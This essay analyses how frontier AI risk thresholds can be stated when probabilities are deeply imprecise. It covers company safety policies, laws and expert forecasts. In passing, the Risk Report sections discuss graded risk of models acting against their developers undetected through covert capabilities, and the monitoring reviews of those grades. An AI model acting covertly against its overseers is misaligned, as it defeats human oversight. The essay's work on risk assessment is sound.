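# Stating frontier AI risk thresholds when probabilities are deeply imprecise

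## What a risk threshold is, and what it means for a probability to be imprecise

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company, a regulator or a society will accept from some activity. Regulators of aircraft, shipping and nuclear power have long set such limits as numbers. The idea is newer in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The harms at issue there include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help and a developer losing control of a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

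A risk threshold is useful only if there is an estimate to compare with it. Older industries can use long accident records to narrow their estimates. Frontier AI has few such records, and careful people can arrive at probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more. A probability is deeply imprecise when the evidence does not single out one value, even roughly, and reasonable estimates differ by large factors. Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model whose probability of being dangerous exceeds one in a hundred, and the evidence about a particular model is compatible with anything from one in a thousand to one in ten. It isn't obvious whether the developer may release the model, or what would have to be added to the rule to settle the question.

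### Limits on risk, on capability and on computation

In AI safety, the word "threshold" refers to several different limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts them by the quantity each one applies to.

A risk threshold is stated in terms of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit names an event, a probability and a unit of exposure, and it would mean little if any of these were missing. A limit for AI could be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. This limits an increase over some baseline, whereas the aviation rule limits an absolute level. Many regulatory thresholds for deaths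 are curves that set a different maximum probability for each number of deaths, so that an accident killing a thousand people has to be rarer than one killing ten.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, has one for chemical and biological weapons. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and deploy such weapons, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The definition contains no probability. Evaluators have to judge what the system can do, with some discretion over what counts as "significantly", but they don't have to estimate how often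 anyone will try to use it for this purpose.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

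These quantities get harder to measure as they get closer to what people care about. A developer can forecast the number of training operations before training begins, and can test the model's abilities once it exists. Harm also depends on many other things, including how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute as a first filter and capability as the main working trigger. They consider a risk threshold the ideal basis for a decision, but think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle decisions alone.

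Developers that use capability thresholds still face the difficulty of stating a probability, because somebody has to decide which level of capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first set a risk threshold, then model the paths from capability to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards. Any imprecision in the risk estimate then carries over to the capability threshold. A developer that skips the estimate still makes a judgement about likelihood but does not write it down. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the surrounding circumstances, which makes the associated safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

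### Expected value, chance and ignorance

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised an example that helps show how imprecision affects a decision. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 1/3 × $100 + 2/3 × $0, or about $33.33. This is the average payoff over a long run of such bets, and it is a sensible measure of what one bet is worth to someone who values every extra dollar equally.

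Now consider a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black. The urn's contents fix the chance of drawing a black ball, but the bettor knows only that it lies somewhere from zero, if the urn holds no black balls, to 2/3, if it holds sixty. Counting the balls would reveal the exact chance without changing it. A count would tell the bettor nothing new about the chance of red, which is already known to be 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect "risky" if its outcomes have known probabilities and "ambiguous" if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

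Nothing in the description favours black over yellow, so a bettor might deal with this ignorance by giving each colour half of the remaining 2/3. Black then has probability 1/3, and the bet on black is worth $33.33, the same as the bet on red, even though red's probability comes from a count of balls and black's comes only from having no reason to favour black or yellow.

Many people don't treat them as the same. Given a choice between a bet on red and a bet on black, they choose red. Given a choice between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", they choose "black or yellow", whose probability they know to be 2/3. No single probability b for black fits both choices. Preferring red, which has probability 1/3, to black requires b to be less than 1/3. The probability of "red or yellow" is 1 − b, so preferring "black or yellow" requires 1 − b to be less than 2/3, and therefore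 b to be more than 1/3. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many people who make them act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. The choices violate the axioms of rational choice proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, who also violated them when Ellsberg asked him.

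The significance of this pattern is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as robust among many experimental subjects, but reports experiments in which it was less common than its reputation suggests. It also cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who attribute the choices to a habit of suspicion learned in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet often knows something and a wary bettor avoids odds that the other side could have rigged. If they are right, the choices are not evidence for a new theory of probability. But the psychology matters little for a risk threshold, because someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black still has better grounds for one probability than for the other, and the number 1/3 alone doesn't record that difference.

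### Sets of probabilities

The alternative is to keep every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, with the total equal to one. The set of these remaining distributions is called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the approach to the philosopher Isaac Levi's work in the 1970s and the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book.

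For the urn, every distribution in the set gives red 1/3, black some value b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remainder, 2/3 − b. Only 61 urns are possible, with anything from zero to sixty black balls, but the set usually includes the values in between too, since a person torn between two possible urns might reasonably settle on a weighted average of them. The set is like a committee, an image the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses. Each member holds one precise opinion, and the members all agree about red but disagree about black.

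The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Both are 1/3 for red. The lower probability is 0 and the upper is 2/3 for black, and also for yellow. Both are 2/3 for the event "black or yellow", because any distribution in the set that gives less to black gives that much more to yellow.

Each distribution in the set also gives an expected value for a bet. The smallest of these values is the bet's lower expectation, and the largest is its upper expectation. For $100 bets on the urn, the results are as follows:

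| The bet pays $100 on | Expected value if black has probability b | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $100 × b | $0 | $66.67 |
| red or yellow | $100 × (1 − b) | $33.33 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The two bets that Ellsberg's subjects tended to choose are the ones with no spread between the lower and the upper figure.

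The range from 0 to 2/3 for black does not imply that values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. If the bettor had grounds for weighting the possible urns, the weighted average would be a single probability. The credal set is for cases where the bettor has no such grounds.

A credal set also need not contain a true chance. The urn has one, which a count would reveal. Other cases are different, and Levi and Walley both insisted on the distinction. Whether a newly trained AI model is able and disposed to cause a catastrophe is a fact about that model, and nobody can sample a thousand identical models to see how often they turn out badly. A probability here expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the model is dangerous. The evidence may be too thin to support one number, or there may be plenty of it but with conflicting test results. In either case,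 a person can fully understand the evidence and still have no good reason to write 0.02 instead of 0.005.

### The release example

A small invented example can test the possible rules. Its numbers are not estimates for any real model. A developer has trained a model that is either dangerous or not, and p is the probability that it is dangerous. The developer can release the model openly, release it to a limited group of customers, release it with strong safeguards, or hold it back. The payoffs are gains and losses to society as a whole, in billions of dollars.

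| Option | If not dangerous | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +10 | −1,000 | 10 − 1010p |
| Limited release | +7.7 | −500 | 7.7 − 507.7p |
| Safeguarded release | +6 | −100 | 6 − 106p |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected value. For open release, this is 10 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = 10 − 1010p, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

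This example makes several simplifying assumptions. Every dollar counts the same, so losing a trillion is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing a billion, which many people would dispute where the loss consists of deaths. The developer's choice affects how much damage a dangerous model does, but not p. Holding back has no downside, although in reality it would forgo benefits and might leave the field to a less careful rival. There are also only two states, dangerous and not dangerous, so p determines the whole distribution, and the credal set amounts to an interval of values for p. The urn has three colours, so giving an interval for each colour would not capture how the probabilities of black and yellow vary together.

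The developer's evidence may leave open every value of p from 0.001 to 0.05, or every value from 0.001 to 0.10. Even the narrower interval spans a factor of fifty, which is enough for deep imprecision. The expected values at the ends of these intervals and at 0.01, in billions of dollars rounded to one decimal place, are:

| Option | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
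| Open release | 9.0 | −0.1 | −40.5 | −91.0 |
| Limited release | 7.2 | 2.6 | −17.7 | −43.1 |
| Safeguarded release | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.7 | −4.6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of each kind of release falls steadily as p rises, so its upper expectation is its value at p = 0.001. Its lower expectation is its value at p = 0.05 on the narrower evidence and at p = 0.10 on the wider. Moving from the narrower to the wider evidence therefore reduces the lower expectations but doesn't change the upper ones. For safeguarded release, the lower expectation falls from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 4.6.

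The ranking of the four options also depends heavily on p. Open release has the highest expected value when p is 0.001 and by far the lowest when p is 0.05. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The bet with the highest expected value changes when that probability passes 2/5 and again when it passes 2/3, both within the range. Troffaes observes that a person who insists on one probability can always find a best bet, but that the answer depends on a choice of number that the evidence does nothing to support.

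The threshold in this example is that p, the probability that the model is dangerous, must not exceed 0.01. The definition of "dangerous" fixes the severity. The limit applies equally to open and safeguarded release, although the loss from releasing a dangerous model is ten times as large if the release is open. The expected value of open release falls to zero when p is about 0.0099, close to the threshold, while that of safeguarded release stays positive until p is about 0.057. A regulator thinking of open release might therefore choose 0.01, but for a developer with strong safeguards, that limit would be much stricter than expected value requires.

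If p were known exactly, whether it was 0.004 or 0.03, anyone could tell whether the model met the limit. But the limit of 0.01 lies inside both intervals, so they don't settle whether the model meets it. The lower probability is a tenth of the limit, while the upper probability is five times the limit on the narrower evidence and ten times on the wider. A developer who wanted a single figure could get a pass or a fail from the same evidence about the model. The ordinary midpoint of the narrower interval is 0.0255, which would fail the model, while the geometric mean, the natural midpoint when estimates differ by factors, is about 0.007, which would pass it.

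In addition to the limit of 0.01, a threshold for cases like this must specify whether the developer should state the probability as one number, an interval or a set of distributions, and how to compare that statement with the limit.

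## How AI developers and laws state their thresholds now

Six documents set most of the terms on which leading American and European developers release frontier models. Three are company safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025). The European Union's Code of Practice (July 2025) gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The other two are state laws: California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

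None of these texts sets a maximum probability of harm. Several give a number for the size of the harm, but all describe its likelihood in words.

| Document | How much harm | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | "catastrophic", in the plain meaning of the word | people must not become "significantly more likely" to cause it |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
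| Google DeepMind's framework | "severe" | a model's help must add "expected harm" on that scale |
| EU Code of Practice | the AI Act's "systemic risk" | the risk must be "acceptable", with a "safety margin" |
| SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | a "foreseeable and material risk" |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | an "unreasonable risk" |

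The two state laws let developers decide what likelihood of harm is too high. California's SB 53 uses "foreseeable and material risk" only to define the risks it covers, and doesn't forbid any level of risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their own thresholds. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor, who signed the act that December, removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. If the ban had survived, a court would have had to decide without guidance from the statute whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths was unreasonable.

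The EU Code comes closest to asking for a probability. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in numbers, words or a mixture. They must also define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for weak evidence, such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and for safeguards that may work less well than expected.

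This responds directly to imprecision, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or which figure it applies to. In the release example, where the limit on p is 0.01, a tenfold margin would require an estimate of 0.001 or less. The lower end of the developer's interval just meets that requirement, while the upper end is fifty times too high on the narrower evidence and a hundred times too high on the wider. A signatory could therefore satisfy the margin or miss it badly on the same evidence, depending on which end of the interval it uses.

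Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" also involves a probability, but the company gives no figure for it. OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open entirely new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. Such a threshold can change what a developer does without stating a probability. In August 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

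### Where Anthropic's policy is exact

The numbers in the policy describe capability. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons probably related to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the computation and three times the efficiency, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

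The same definition sets a lower standard of proof for the cause of the doubling than for the doubling itself. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, but it only has to find it "plausible" that automation accounts for much of it. This is a small rule for deciding under imprecision, in which doubt about the cause, but not about the speed, counts towards crossing the threshold.

Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026, clarifying that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a fair reason, but the revision also shows how unsettled a threshold's meaning can still be as models approach it.

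Once a model crosses a threshold, the policy states its requirements in words rather than numbers. For weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the relevant people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This limits the increase in likelihood, but the size of that increase depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. If a person's chance of succeeding goes from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, it has risen tenfold, but by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A reader could call either figure significant or insignificant.

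These standards are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them alone. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make the strong argument.

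An earlier version of the policy also had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to say confidently how large a buffer should be. The difficulty has grown since. In a February 2026 update to its page on the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier form of the automated-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

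### Verbal grades in the Risk Reports

The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but in practice they give their conclusions in words rather than numbers.

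Anthropic's reports use words to grade misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic kept "very low" for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview but judged the risk to be higher than for previous models. "Very low" must therefore cover a range of unstated width.

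In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the document that describes the models and their testing. Its summary had called alignment risk "low", while a later section called it "very low", so the company changed the summary to "very low". Without a scale for these terms, a reader cannot tell whether the error was a factor of two or a hundred.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) then raised the general grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also changed the heading from "Sabotage", used in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Comparing the two grades therefore assumes that the two headings cover roughly the same risk.

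The August grade rests on a calculation of sorts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out its structure. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm left after mitigation, and it is a sum of three parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk by unlisted routes + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Covered risk arises without anyone intending it and works through one of eight routes that Anthropic lists. It is itself a sum over three kinds of misalignment: the kind already known to exist, an unknown kind that is severe and pervasive (present across a wide range of inputs), and an unknown kind that is severe but appears only in particular contexts. Each of these is a product:

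risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The post gives these grades for the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, pervasive | very low | no grade | somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | low, for probability and harm together | | low |

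The claim headings in Anthropic's August report fit this reading. For example, they describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Neither the headings nor the post gives a number for any of the grades.

That matters when the grades are multiplied. Suppose "high" means anything from 0.5 to 1 and "low" means anything from 0.01 to 0.1, with harm expressed as a share of a full catastrophe. These ranges are invented but plausible. The product for known misalignment is then between 0.00005 (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01) and 0.01 (1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each input is uncertain by at most a factor of ten, but the product is uncertain by a factor of 200. The product for unknown pervasive misalignment can't be calculated because the harm has no grade, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the very low probability.

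Several of the factors also depend on the same assumption, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer's wishes without the developer noticing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Correlated errors can make a product of small numbers badly misleading. Suppose two factors are each 0.01 if the shared assumption holds, giving a product of 0.0001. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and both factors would then be 0.5, the expected product is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.0126. That is more than a hundred times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the assumption is false.

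A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz observes that this alone puts the total at "low" or above. If the words kept the same meaning throughout, the total could not have been "very low".

Anthropic seems to have arrived at "low" differently. According to Mowshowitz, the company concluded from its claims that covered risk was very low, then graded it one step higher as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the grade for uncertainty is sensible and resembles judging a model by its upper probability, but it makes the grade ambiguous. "Low" could mean that harm has become more probable, or that the best estimate hasn't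 changed but the range around it has widened. In the release example, the corresponding change is from an interval of 0.001 to 0.05 to one of 0.001 to 0.10, so readers can see that only the upper end has moved.

In August, Anthropic also raised its February grade for the more basic chemical and biological threats, though not above "low", as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February grade was wrong because Anthropic had not noticed a failure in its classifiers, the automatic filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An estimate can allow for such failures only if it includes some probability that the facts behind it are mistaken, and readers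 can't tell from a bare "very low" whether it does.

### Outside reviews of the grades

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which had graded the risk as low. METR decided that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but did not rule out that the risk was low. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, objects in particular to a survey about how people used the model. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys, meaning answers that are right about as often as the respondents expect.

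By August the evidence had become harder to interpret. Anthropic kept the grade at "low", but ai.rud.is judged that it did so with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models now scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. METR had much more access this time, including to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

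I would not read those two findings as a contradiction, since an early warning ought to come while risk is still low.

The finding about the threshold matters more here, because capability thresholds are meant to spare developers from estimating a probability. Even reviewers with extensive access could say only that it was plausible the model had crossed the threshold. A developer needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, just as it would if the threshold were a probability of 0.01.

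Limited access and independence restrict what such reviews can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports for adding transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

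### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold, which would give the verbal thresholds a numerical basis. None of the three companies' frameworks shows such a derivation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that society will accept an added probability of 0.001 per year that somebody carries out a catastrophic attack with a model's help. When the numbers are small, that probability is roughly the expected number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If analysts expect one attempt a year, the model must not raise the chance of success above 0.001. If they expect one attempt in a hundred years, the limit is 0.1. A hundredfold disagreement about attempts therefore becomes a hundredfold disagreement about where the capability threshold belongs, which is the difference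 between a model that gives an amateur one chance in ten of succeeding and one that gives one chance in a thousand.

The written derivation lets critics see and challenge the disputed number, though the number remains imprecise. It would also make it harder for a company to move a threshold for convenience, because the company would at least have to say which of its estimates had changed. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

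The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI, makes a more basic criticism in its 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A developer that continues development until its tests reveal a danger is assuming that the tests will reveal it in time and that adequate safeguards will then be available. The frameworks give no probability for either assumption, but the plan makes little sense unless both are quite likely to be true.

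In the release example, the evidence doesn't settle whether the model meets the limit, so the decision depends on this default. A developer that stops only when danger has been demonstrated would release the model, while one that requires safety to be demonstrated first would hold it back.

Anthropic's policy partly answers MIRI's criticism, because under its standard the developer has to supply a "strong argument" for safety. But the company treats that standard as a recommendation to the industry and promises to meet it unilaterally only in limited circumstances. A developer that insisted on proof of safety while the evidence was this thin might never release anything, and Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals would then fully apply. MIRI's criticism is most persuasive as a demand that developers state how confident they are in their tests and safeguards, but it doesn't by itself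 establish how confident they would need to be.

### Limiting perplexity instead of probability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human ability. They want laboratories to agree on a series of these limits, The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

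Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words (or fragments of words) that actually come next. If a model gives probability 1/2 to one word and 1/32 to the next, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, the same as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum, and models could not go below it without further safeguards.

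This measure appeals to regulators because two laboratories using the same text and method should get nearly the same answer for the same model. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to the next word, which anyone can check against the text, and it requires no estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. Like other measures near the computation end of the scale from computation to capability to harm, perplexity can be measured precisely without establishing how dangerous the model is. Someone still has to judge that danger when setting the floor, and judge whether the safeguards are "adequate" when enforcing it.

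Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its prediction of text. If he is right, two models with the same perplexity could carry very different risks, so a perplexity limit would leave the probability of harm uncertain by a large factor, even though everyone can measure perplexity to several decimal places.

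## Where AI risk estimates come from, and how far apart they are

AI has no long accident record, so analysts estimate its risks in other ways. They ask experts and skilled forecasters for a probability, multiply the probabilities of the steps in an imagined attack, connect those steps in a network that they can update with new test results, or ask insurance underwriters to price events that have never happened. Several studies that use these methods cover human-caused epidemics, and their results support the premise that the probabilities of such epidemics are deeply imprecise.

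### Asking experts and forecasters

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

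The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. That is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, above the original 0.3%, which happens to equal the invented limit on added annual risk in the previous section, so whether AI met that limit would depend on slight changes in the forecasts.

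Medians also hide how much people disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the group gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

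Each person is also unsure of their own answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A range of best guesses, like the one from 0.005% to 1%, therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

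A survey can report a narrow interval even when its respondents disagree widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average. If 100 experts had answered the question, for example, an interval this narrow would be consistent with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about 24 percentage points, more than the average itself.

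Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Their panel put the five-year risk from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even with practical mitigations in place. The 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic comes to about 1.5% over five years. These figures are compatible, because an expensive cyberattack counts towards only the first. But a lawmaker who took the probability from one survey and the definition of harm from the other could be wrong by a factor of six or more.

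The experts who answer may also be unrepresentative. A forum post, *We don't know how concerned experts are*, points out that Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 completed the survey, which they had been told could take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on the subject may worry about it more than their colleagues do. That could bias the median, but it wouldn't explain why people who take part in such surveys disagree so much.

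### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Analysts can also divide a catastrophe into parts that are easier to judge. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI helps science and engineering graduates plan an attack and increases the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The report estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the expected death toll also depends on an uncertain estimate of severity. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

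Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a more detailed method for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they calculated:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the attack works about 13% of the time, so a modest improvement at every step roughly doubles the chance of success.

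For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. These experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and made a second set of estimates. A simulation repeatedly drew a full set of values from one expert at a time, so its results reflected both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

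The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed one. Ideally, those furthest from the group's average would have given the widest ranges, but some did this much less consistently than others, with correlations between distance and width ranging from 0.08 to 0.8. The expected damage, which is the mean of the simulated results, was higher than at least three-quarters of them. A limit on expected harm would therefore depend heavily on extreme cases, which Murray and colleagues say experts find hard to estimate intuitively.

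For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. They compared its estimates with those of the human experts on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model's and the humans' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold.

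In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. The way an estimator states uncertainty can therefore affect whether AI appears to raise or lower the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

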